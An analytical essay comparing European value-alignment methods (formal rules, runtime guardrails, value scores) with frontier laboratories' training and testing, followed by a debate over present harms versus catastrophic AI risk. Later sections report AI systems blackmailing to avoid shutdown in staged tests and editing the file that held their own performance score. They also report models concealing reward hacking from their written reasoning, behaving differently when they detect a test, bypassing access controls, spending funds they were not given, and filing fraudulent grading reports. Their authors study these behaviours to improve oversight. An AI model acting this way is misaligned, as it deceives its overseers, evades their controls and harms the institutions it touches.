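| Conflict | In some situation, the system cannot obey all the rules | 20 |
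| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change nothing | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules rule out one of the system's purposes | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow a harm on the list | 38 |

The total is 68, but the abstract gives 62. The tool also raised six false alarms, and someone may have subtracted them from a total that already excluded them.

The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand and missed these problems. Most of the 20 conflicts would have been hard to spot because they depended on two or three particular conditions out of 20 or more. Over half of the problems were gaps, and the most common repair was to add a rule. This suggests that the main difficulty in writing ethical rules is thinking of everything, and the software helps with that only if someone has listed the harm. People also have to decide what counts as a harm. In one case, the participants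 had to discuss whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors was bad at all.

The results should also be read with caution because the study had no control group and all eight people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper, although they did not build the tool. The method also skips one class of conflicts, so some may remain even when it finds none. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports that the developers have since improved the tool's interface and diagnostics and tried the new version with four people from different disciplines.

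### Building and verifying the robot

In the fourth stage, developers connect the rules to the real system. The ALMI team plans to use training data with situations labelled as complying with or breaking the rules, and to add separate guardrails that monitor the running robot and block forbidden actions. Because the guardrails are separate, developers can change a rule without retraining the robot.

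The fifth stage checks the design against the rules before deployment. In one flawed design for ALMI, the robot finished its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool returned a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and calls for help after five minutes instead of four, even though she has assented.

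Getir Yaman and colleagues found a subtler fault in a design for the dressing robot. The design satisfied three of its four rules but broke the fourth. Under that rule, if the robot abandons dressing the user, she has two minutes to agree to another attempt. If she does not agree, the robot must call support, provided she assents. An engineer had separately required the robot to call support within one minute of a fall. If she falls and the robot abandons the dressing, it cannot both give her two minutes and call within one. The four rules did not conflict, so only a check of the design could reveal the fault.

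The formal version of the rule "try again within two minutes, otherwise call support" forbids calling support before the two minutes are up, even though the ordinary English wording does not. This is because a formal rule blocks the events it mentions until the point at which it requires them. A person who has fallen could therefore be left waiting for help, and the lawyers and ethicists who approve the rule could easily miss this side effect. One remedy that Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest is to treat a call after a fall and a call about dressing as different events.

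### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

An Italian-led team with Italian and German funding has gone furthest with the fourth stage. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that guides diabetes patients through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Their software monitors the conditions, works out which rule applies, and has the robot carry out the response.

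The team ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software selected the expected response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The delay grew roughly with the square of the size of the rule set, but it should be negligible for sets as large as any published so far. The tests fed the conditions directly to the software, so they did not show what happens when a camera or microphone gives a wrong reading. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot. The robot cannot yet enforce time limits, so it could not follow ALMI's rules about emergency calls, for which time limits are essential.

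A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the expected responses came from the same reading of the rules as the software. That reading differs from York's. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translated SLEEC rules into classical logic so that a defeater counts only if all the earlier ones also apply, whereas at York the last defeater that applies takes precedence, whether or not the earlier ones apply.

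The difference matters for one of the rehabilitation rules. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The rule has three defeaters: if she did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her; if it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do; and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts her knee, the robot alerts the nurse on York's reading. On the Italian reading, the first defeater does not apply, so the robot shows her the next exercise, and the test counts this as correct.

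De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order as a proportionate response and leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. That may be acceptable for this robot. But two groups can interpret the same English sentence differently, so stakeholders need to approve both a rule's wording and what it does in particular cases.

### Who chooses the rules?

Townsend and colleagues argue that the rules get their legitimacy from dialogue with stakeholders. They do not expect dialogue to settle every disagreement, and accept that it may expose deeper ones. Calinescu and colleagues add that if the participants cannot agree, cancelling the project is a good outcome. The principle is admirable, but a company that has already spent millions on a robot would probably find it easier to replace the participants than to cancel the project.

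The evaluations have involved a narrow range of people. The eight who wrote the 233 rules were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts from computing-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC. Neither group was chosen to represent patients, carers or nurses.

Even this small group of experts disagreed about the reason for one rule, which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought the rule protected her autonomy, while a third considered it simply a legal requirement. The researchers sided with the third and removed autonomy from the list of principles behind the rule. The change doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, but anyone who later revises the rule will see a different reason for it.

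As with the Swedish glass box, an advantage of explicit rules is that outsiders can dispute them. For example, a carer can object to a four-minute wait without understanding formal logic.

### What assent leaves out

ALMI's rule protects autonomy only weakly because it requires no more than the user's assent. It acts on her answer without checking whether she understood the question, even though she has a cognitive impairment. VALAWAI's planned questionnaire has the opposite gap, since it does not cover whether staff followed the patient's decision.

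The measure also has only two values, so "no", "I'm not sure" and "give me a minute" all count as not assenting. In York's formal version, the robot reads the measure once, when the rule is triggered. If the user refuses and changes her mind 20 seconds later, the prohibition still applies until it expires. Calinescu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that consent is an ongoing process that may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

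The repair to R3 makes the proxy even weaker. The original rule stopped the robot from calling for four minutes after the user refused, but the revised rule lets it call after one minute despite her refusal. The checker cannot flag this as a problem, because the shorter ban is consistent with the other rules. The developers could not keep the four-minute ban and add an exception for smoke detected partway through, because SLEEC evaluates conditions only at the start. They would need a way to cancel a ban early.

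Some conditions are also matters of degree. The dressing robot has to decide whether a user is "highly distressed", perhaps from her heart rate, face and tone of voice, and a tiny change in the estimate can reverse its response. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. This would suit distress better than a sharp threshold, though someone still has to decide how to weigh degrees of distress against degrees of privacy.

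### Agents built on language models

Language models can already help people write and debug the rules. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use one to explain a checker's output in plain language. This helps lawyers, who cannot be expected to read a list of clock ticks, but they would struggle to notice if the explanation were wrong.

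It is less clear that SLEEC rules suit agents built on language models. Calinescu and colleagues intend their process for AI agents in general, and mention a health chatbot that adapts its tone to a patient's culture and disabilities. But the rules depend on a fixed list of events. ALMI has one way to call emergency support, so a guardrail can block it. A language-model agent with access to a phone could text the user's daughter and ask her to call an ambulance, which would defeat the purpose of the rule without triggering the forbidden event. The developers could add an event for texting, but they would have to anticipate every such route.

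Conversation is harder still because nothing in a chatbot's output marks when it becomes disrespectful. Another model would have to judge each reply, and the rule would be only as reliable as that judgement.

The approach is more promising where an agent acts through a short list of tools, such as sending a message, making a payment or unlocking a door. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcement software does not depend on how the underlying system makes decisions, so a similar layer could sit between a language model and its tools. The fifth stage is much harder to transfer, because York's tools verify a robot by comparing the rules with a model of its control software, and a large language model has no comparable design to check.

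## How these ideas of alignment compare with those of frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to align systems whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. Their safety researchers train a model to behave well, look for situations where it doesn't, and increasingly examine its internal activity to find out why. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a lot about each step. *Alignment*, Anthropic's description of its alignment team, gives the goal as models that remain "helpful, honest, and harmless". Alignment in this sense is about a model's behaviour and character, and has little to do with the effects of norms, which VALAWAI's formula measures.

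### Feedback, a constitution and tests

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training process favours those with high scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people who see two answers to a question and choose the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns scores *r* that predict their choices:

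$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If answer *A* scores one point higher than *B*, the preference model predicts that people will choose *A* 73% of the time. Another AI model can also make the comparisons, usually by following written principles.

The score *r* serves much the same purpose as VALAWAI's function for determining whether one state is better than another, but it comes from a large network rather than a formula that a doctor could read.

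Laboratories now write down their principles at length. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. The constitution has about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) argues for explaining the reasons behind the company's intentions instead of only stating them. Anthropic uses "values" to mean dispositions it wants Claude to have, whereas VALAWAI's values belong to people and the software represents them.

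Frontier laboratories test alignment mostly by counting failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded, but notes that benchmarks and automated audits can quantify common failures such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. The models improved on all ten without becoming less capable.

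### Five questions

| Approach | What is aligned? | With whose values? | Where are the values held? | What counts as evidence? | Which failure is feared? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VALAWAI | Norms, decisions and recommendations | Those of users and professionals, such as doctors | In explicit taxonomies and formulas | Alignment scores; agreement with people's judgements | Users trust a system that only seems to understand values |
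| Hybrid Intelligence Centre | A team of people and machines | Those of the people in the team or consultation | In models of people and in symbolic rules | Team results; agreement with human readers | People rely on a machine beyond its competence |
| Responsible AI at Umeå | An organisation's use of a system | Those in law and in the organisation's stated interpretation | In requirements outside the system | An observer's record of inputs and outputs | Nobody answers for harm |
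| UK verification and SLEEC | A machine's design and behaviour | Those of the stakeholders who write the rules | In formal rules and explicit goals | Proofs, counterexamples and tests | The machine breaks a requirement in an untested situation |
| Frontier laboratories | A general-purpose model | Those the company writes down | In the trained network, guided by a document | Failure rates; signs in internal activity | A capable model deceives people or does harm to reach a goal |

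The European programmes resemble each other more than they resemble the laboratories in where they keep values. All of them keep at least some values in a form that people can read and software uses directly. People can also read Anthropic's constitution, but software does not use it directly when Claude answers a question. Training has to transfer its content into the network, and Anthropic acknowledges in its introduction to the document that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Akata and colleagues anticipated both options in the Dutch agenda, which lists three ways to constrain a system that learns: put the constraint into its reward, write it in symbols, or limit what the system tries while learning. The laboratories mainly rely on the first.

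The European programmes have a better principle for deciding whose values count, but their practice is not much better. Anthropic describes its constitution as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. External reviewers and several Claude models contributed to it, but a patient in Barcelona, for example, has no vote. However, VALAWAI consulted only three doctors about its formulas, and the 233 SLEEC rules came from the study's own co-authors. A laboratory can also apply its document to any subject a user raises, whereas the local method has to be repeated for each hospital ward.

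A model checker covers every state of a formal model that may misdescribe the real system, while a laboratory tests the real system but only in some situations. Even if real conversations resemble the tests, a system that passes 1,000 staged tests without a failure could still fail in up to about 0.3% of conversations at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 in a million.

The European programmes and the frontier laboratories disagree most about what could go wrong. Akata and colleagues cite manipulated elections and Facebook messages that led to ethnic and religious violence as examples of poor alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the company's own models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss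 of control, which includes an assessment of cheating and overreach. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and worries mainly about future ones.

Most of the European methods assume that testing a system does not change how it behaves. The British researchers are a partial exception, because they want to check a system's goals as well as its behaviour.

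### Relatives ask the assistant to hide a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer questions from patients and their families. A patient's scan shows advanced cancer. Her son and daughter ask the assistant to tell her she has an infection, because they believe the truth would destroy her will to live. The next morning she asks what the scan found. Each approach's published methods would probably apply as follows.

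VALAWAI's software would treat the lie as a conflict between values. If the lie keeps her calm, a formula that compares her condition before and after could give it a good score for beneficence. Its score for autonomy should be low, because the hospital's doctors said that staff must inform a patient unless she prefers not to know. Under that rule, her children's wishes don't matter. However, the planned questionnaire covers only whether someone informed her about each treatment, so a formula based on it could miss a lie about her diagnosis.

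The project's contract-based model has a worse problem here because it learns from feedback. The children would thank the assistant for lying, and the patient would not complain because she would not know, so the assistant could learn that concealment bothers nobody. A contractualist would instead ask whether the patient could reasonably agree to the lie, and she surely could not unless she had asked not to know.

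A system from the Hybrid Intelligence Centre would more likely start by asking the patient how much she wants to know, record her answer as an explicit fact, and bring in a doctor. This seems the best first step, and it requires no moral theory. But the centre's work on theory of mind also shows the danger that an agent that models the patient's beliefs could work out which lie she would accept.

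Researchers at Umeå would want the hospital to decide in advance what honesty requires, such as that no message to a patient contradicts her medical record. An observer could then catch the word "infection" if it contradicted the record, but not an assistant that replied "your doctor will discuss the results with you" every day for a week. In either case, the hospital would be responsible and could not blame the software or the family.

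A SLEEC rule might require the assistant to alert a doctor within ten minutes when a patient asks for her results, unless she has declined to hear them. If someone added a rule to withhold results at relatives' request, a checker could find the conflict before it affected any patient. But the checker could not determine whether a particular sentence is misleading.

A laboratory would train the model on similar conversations and then test it with many simulated families. The model would probably refuse to lie, tell the children why, and help them prepare for the conversation with their mother. It could also respond to a new argument that no fixed rule would cover, such as a promise they made to her years ago. The laboratory could not guarantee this behaviour to the hospital. A simple external check is stronger evidence for the outright lie, but the hospital depends much more on the model's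 judgement for the evasive answer.

### Is curated data enough?

In their CORDIS report, VALAWAI's partners call it insufficient to align AI systems simply with curated data. Anthropic has since tested something close to this claim. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model can prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The others offer it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas:

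| Added training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right action but made little difference. Using Anthropic's preference model to choose examples worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at evaluating such situations. Results improved when researchers temporarily added instructions, such as to value honesty and openness, while generating the answers. The model then discussed the ethics of its choice instead of just ignoring the bad option.

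The last row is the most interesting because the user has the dilemma, not the model. The relatives' request would fit this dataset well. For each example, Claude wrote a scenario based on one part of the constitution, improved it, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer with that part at hand. Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The dataset needed only about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader audit.

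VALAWAI's criticism therefore holds for examples of good behaviour but not for data in general. Kutasov and colleagues fixed the problem with more curated data, which differed mainly in including good reasons. This supports the project's view that justification matters but weakens the case for a special architecture to provide it.

In another experiment, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in tests from 65% to 19%, which is still far from safe. None of the stories was about blackmail, so the model had generalised from different material. Similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

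Some results also suggest that a model can learn about values without fully adopting them. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". In one test based on a story, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. This is close to Steels's distinction between representing a value and acting on it.

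Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic about alignment training in general. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some data that generalises well but no method that always does. A hospital should therefore be careful about using a model's behaviour in a blackmail test to predict how it will treat a frightened family.

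### A workspace that nobody designed

VALAWAI's partners built a global workspace by hand because they thought value-awareness needed one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that something similar developed in Claude during ordinary training. The researchers looked for internal patterns that, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to produce a particular word later. They call these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, which measures how changes in one set of quantities affect another. By checking which patterns are active, they can read a list of words that the model has not written.

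To test whether these patterns affect Claude's answers, the researchers replaced one with another. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, and when they swapped it for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight. When they removed the most active patterns, Claude still wrote fluently but almost lost its ability to reason in several steps.

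The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory also informs VALAWAI's design, consider the similarities real. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, they conclude that the J-space makes information available throughout the network, which is their criterion for C1. They also see preliminary signs of C2 (self-monitoring), which seems to appear only when developers train the model to act as an assistant. Claude lacks the continuous, self-sustaining activity of a brain, and the evidence for competition between contents is incomplete. Even so, its workspace is closer to what the theory describes than VALAWAI's message-forwarding software is.

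But a workspace does not make a system behave well. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained it. As it wrote the false figures, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. If that pattern means what it appears to mean, the model represented what was wrong with its action and did it anyway, like Steels's driver at the red light. This counts against the idea that awareness includes alignment.

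The J-space also casts doubt on some of the laboratories' evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the staged dilemma, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the e-mails. When the researchers switched off such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, so the result may not apply to models trained on advice. But it shows that a failure rate of zero can be partly due to a model recognising that it is being tested.

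### When a model stops mentioning its reasons

Laboratories can make an opposite criticism of the European programmes, that writing values down is no use if a learned system ignores them or conceals its reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports some relevant evidence from an accident at Google. A training run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means using shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

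The model's talk of such shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to further details from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. This would mean that the penalty changed the model's writing much more than its behaviour.

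This was a small run that did not produce a released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

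The lesson for VALAWAI is that an assistant's explanations may not reflect how it makes decisions. If a hospital rewarded its assistant for citing autonomy, the assistant would mention autonomy more often but might not respect it more. Dehaene and Naccache mention a simpler example, in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the answer.

The charge fails against software in which explicit values directly determine what the software does. In VALAWAI's treatment planner, a formula fully determines a plan's autonomy score, so the reason for a low score cannot be hidden. The same is true of a guardrail that blocks a forbidden action. Explicit values are weakest when they are only a text that a model has read, as they are at the laboratories. Google's researchers could detect the silent shortcuts only because they examined the solutions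 as well as the model's account of them, which is a good argument for the kind of external check that the Swedish and British researchers want.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This is one reason his team now focuses more on safety work that could produce results within 18 months and less on explaining neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

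Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic trains Claude to do this for its own activity, and already uses monitors based on such tools on working models. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and they are still far from verification in the British sense.

### Combining the approaches

The constitution is already a partial combination, since it is an explicit statement of values that shapes a learned system. Anthropic goes further with what it calls counterfactual reflection training. Researchers trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, and never on how to do the task. The model then behaved less dishonestly on their tests, and patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active while it worked. VALAWAI's C2 layer is supposed to have this kind of effect on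 C1, but in the treatment planner it does not.

Reflection training changes what appears in the J-space, which could make the J-space less useful for detecting dishonesty, just as Google's penalty made written reasoning less useful. Anthropic trained on the model's statements and not directly on the patterns in the J-space, which may reduce this risk. Researchers could check by training a model to deceive and testing whether they can still detect the deception in the J-space after reflection training.

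VALAWAI could borrow the laboratories' intervention method to test whether a learned system uses a value. For example, researchers could suppress the patterns for "consent" in a medical model and check that its advice changes only where consent matters. For now this test would work only roughly, because Anthropic's method finds patterns for single words, and one word doesn't fully capture a value such as autonomy.

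The laboratories could in turn use European material for their tests. Anthropic's automated researchers relied on public benchmarks for problems such as privacy violations. The judgements that VALAWAI plans to collect from clinicians, or a set of SLEEC rules agreed with patients, would make a more specific test for a hospital. Both would need more participants than the published studies had, and a laboratory could use them to see how its general principles work on a ward.

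A sensible design for the patient with cancer would use a language model for the conversations and keep a separate, explicit record of what she has said she wants to know. An enforcement layer like the one De Sanctis and colleagues built could alert a doctor whenever she asks for her results, whatever the model says to her. An observer could compare the model's messages with her record. The hospital should not train the model to satisfy that observer, because the model may learn only which sentences the observer fails to catch.

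## Present harms or catastrophic risk: the dispute over research priorities

An assistant that hides a cancer diagnosis harms one patient, whereas catastrophic risk is the risk that AI harms a whole society or humanity, for example because people lose control of it. Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of harm to prioritise, and the dispute became much more public in 2023. On 30 May, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

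Two weeks later, Gopal Ramchurn took the opposite view at the launch of Responsible AI UK. "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity", he said in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023). He added that people will trust AI only if researchers understand its effects on users' well-being and rights. He gave no reasons for his prediction, as is normal in a press release. His research priorities don't depend on that prediction, since AI's effects on rights would matter even if AI also threatened humanity.

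### The case for present harms

Virginia Dignum does give reasons. In *The AI Paradox* (2026), a post about her book of the same name, she is "skeptical that superintelligent machines are the most urgent threat we face". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People create, deploy and govern AI, so its future depends on their choices.
2. Treating AI as an autonomous decision-maker hides those choices and lets people give up responsibility for them.
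3. The most pressing problems, such as climate change and inequality, come from poor governance and coordination, and more intelligence would not solve them.
4. Keeping people responsible is therefore more urgent than preparing for superintelligence.

In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, Dignum added that people in Gaza, Ethiopia or Nigeria have more central problems than AI. She also criticised the Pope's recent encyclical on AI, which Anthropic helped with, for leaving little room for the people AI has harmed or the workers who prepare its data. According to Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she considers it equally misleading to present AI as a solution to almost everything and as an uncontrollable threat.

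The best reply is that people can choose to build something and then fail to control it, as when a dam bursts. Dignum could rightly answer that the dam's owners are responsible for the flood, but protecting the people downstream also requires engineers who know how to keep dams from bursting.

Noriega and Casanovas defend a similar order of priorities with a different argument in *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, a paper that VALAWAI helped fund. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told the US Senate in July 2023 that, because we do not understand how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), achieving it would present "potential catastrophic risks to humanity, up to and including human extinction". They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should live as if God exists, even without proof, because the stakes are infinite. Such a wager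 gives no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, so they prefer to start with risks that people have experience of managing.

They divide these into three types, by analogy with the components of a share price:

| Type of risk | Where it comes from | Suggested response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inertial | Long-term trends, such as growth in computing power and investment | Monitor AI's effects and adjust policy |
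| Disruptive | Sudden changes, such as the arrival of ChatGPT | Identify new harms and borrow rules from fields such as health and finance |
| Fundamental | The autonomy of AI systems themselves | Prevent harm through governance and explicit values |

For the fundamental type, they give the example of a pathologist who lets an AI system screen tissue samples. If the system makes a mistake, contracts and malpractice insurance help settle who pays, while the pathologist and hospital keep their professional responsibilities. To prevent such mistakes, they recommend building explicit values into the system. They reason that if designers can align a system with a stated value, designers can also align it to avoid a stated harm and measure how well it does so.

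The analogy with share prices is weak, because an AI company's shares can rise while its products do more harm. Noriega and Casanovas also say the catastrophe Russell describes has "a very small likelihood", but the sentence they quote from him gives no probability. Comparing an argument to Pascal's wager is a good objection only if the probability is tiny, which is why it isn't a good objection to buying fire insurance.

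Like the Swedish compliance contracts, liability works only if someone notices the harm, and it also requires that someone survive to be compensated. The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Noriega and Casanovas accept that institutions must also avert extreme risks, and they see the fundamental risk as the autonomy of AI systems, which also worries Russell.

### The case for catastrophic risk

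Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, is probably the most prominent scientist on the other side. Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, gives most of the premises of this argument:

1. AI agents are rapidly getting better at reasoning and planning, and there is a lot of money in automating human tasks.
2. As they improve, researchers observe more deception and self-preservation.
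3. Nobody has solved the problem of making sure that advanced AI follows instructions.
4. An agent that plans better than people and does not follow their instructions could do harm on an enormous scale.
5. Research on control is therefore urgent, and has to succeed before such agents exist.

The first three premises are about things researchers can observe now. The fourth is a prediction, and most of the disagreement is about it.

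Bengio proposes building AI that does not pursue goals. According to Fortune (2025), LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is working on a system that estimates the probability that an answer is correct and can act as a guardrail for companies' AI agents. He presents this as a way to reduce algorithmic bias and deliberate misuse as well as loss of control.

Of the people quoted here, only Bengio has clearly changed his mind. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he dates the change to the arrival of ChatGPT, when he realised that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports that he and Hinton later joined more than 850 public figures in calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Dignum has been consistent; she reportedly opposed including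 long-term risks in the EU's guidelines in 2019. Ramchurn's remark is more than three years old, so it would be unfair to treat it as his verdict on today's agents.

Critics mainly reply that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and points to the physical limits such a system would have to overcome. On this view, researchers can reduce the risk at natural checkpoints along the way by solving ordinary problems, so nobody needs to make preventing extinction a priority. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* treats this as one of three common arguments that have had little rigorous academic examination. The argument is a good one if people notice when AI reaches a checkpoint.

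### Uncertain probabilities

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, found broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but great disagreement about the following years. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this is hard to settle with numbers because data on unprecedented events is scarce or unreliable and such a complex threat is difficult to quantify.

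Noriega and Casanovas define risk as expected cost, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For a funder choosing between projects, what matters is how much each one reduces that cost:

$$\text{expected lives saved} = \Delta p \times N$$

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of the event and *N* is the number of people it would kill.

Suppose a government can spend £10 million either on research into controlling AI or on checking hospital software. The software checks might save 20 lives. If the research would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, counting only the eight billion people alive now. If it would cut the chance by one in a hundred million, it would save 80. Nobody can estimate the reduction precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, so the calculation can't show which option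 would save more lives.

I think this weakens the strong claims on both sides. A very large *N* does not justify spending everything on preventing extinction, because we can get almost any answer by changing a number that nobody can measure. For the same reason, nobody can dismiss the research by calling the risk small. It is more useful to look for evidence about the steps that would come before a catastrophe, such as whether agents get around the limits people set and how soon anyone finds out.

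### The incidents of 2026

There is now some evidence of this kind. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI then set up a page to disclose cases of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them.

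In one case, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website that had blocked its request and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. Another model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". That happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. In the most recent case, from October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

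The best-known case affected the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files there in June. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also warned that the incident may have affected other government systems (The Queenslander, *'Unacceptable': OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website*, 2026).

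Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI may not be the only one to blame, because *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes e-mails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

These cases support Bengio's second and third premises. Agents got around controls in real systems as well as in staged tests, and in at least two cases the model had considered whether it was allowed to do so. The cases also weaken the argument about checkpoints. An agent that breaks into a government website has surely reached a checkpoint, and OpenAI did not notice some of these incidents for months.

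They provide much less support for the fourth premise. Stealing statistics about hospital beds is far less serious than mass harm, and Forlini describes nothing that suggests an agent resisted shutdown. The 19 cases don't give a failure rate either, because OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents completed without incident. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation, so the number of known cases could rise even if the agents are behaving better.

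Some of this evidence also supports Dignum's view that people are responsible for what AI does. OpenAI decided to give its models live internet access during training and evaluation, and decided to block that access after the incidents. The incidents harmed real institutions, and much of the political anger was about a company that did not tell a government what had happened. The evidence fits less well with the idea that loss of control is a distraction from accountability, because a company can hardly answer for actions it doesn't know about.

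### One failure, two kinds of harm

Bengio suspects that OpenAI's automated graders rewarded cheating. If the program that scores a task doesn't detect a cheat, the model gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat next time. In the hospital-bed case, the grader marked some of the model's answers as correct even though the model had bypassed access controls.

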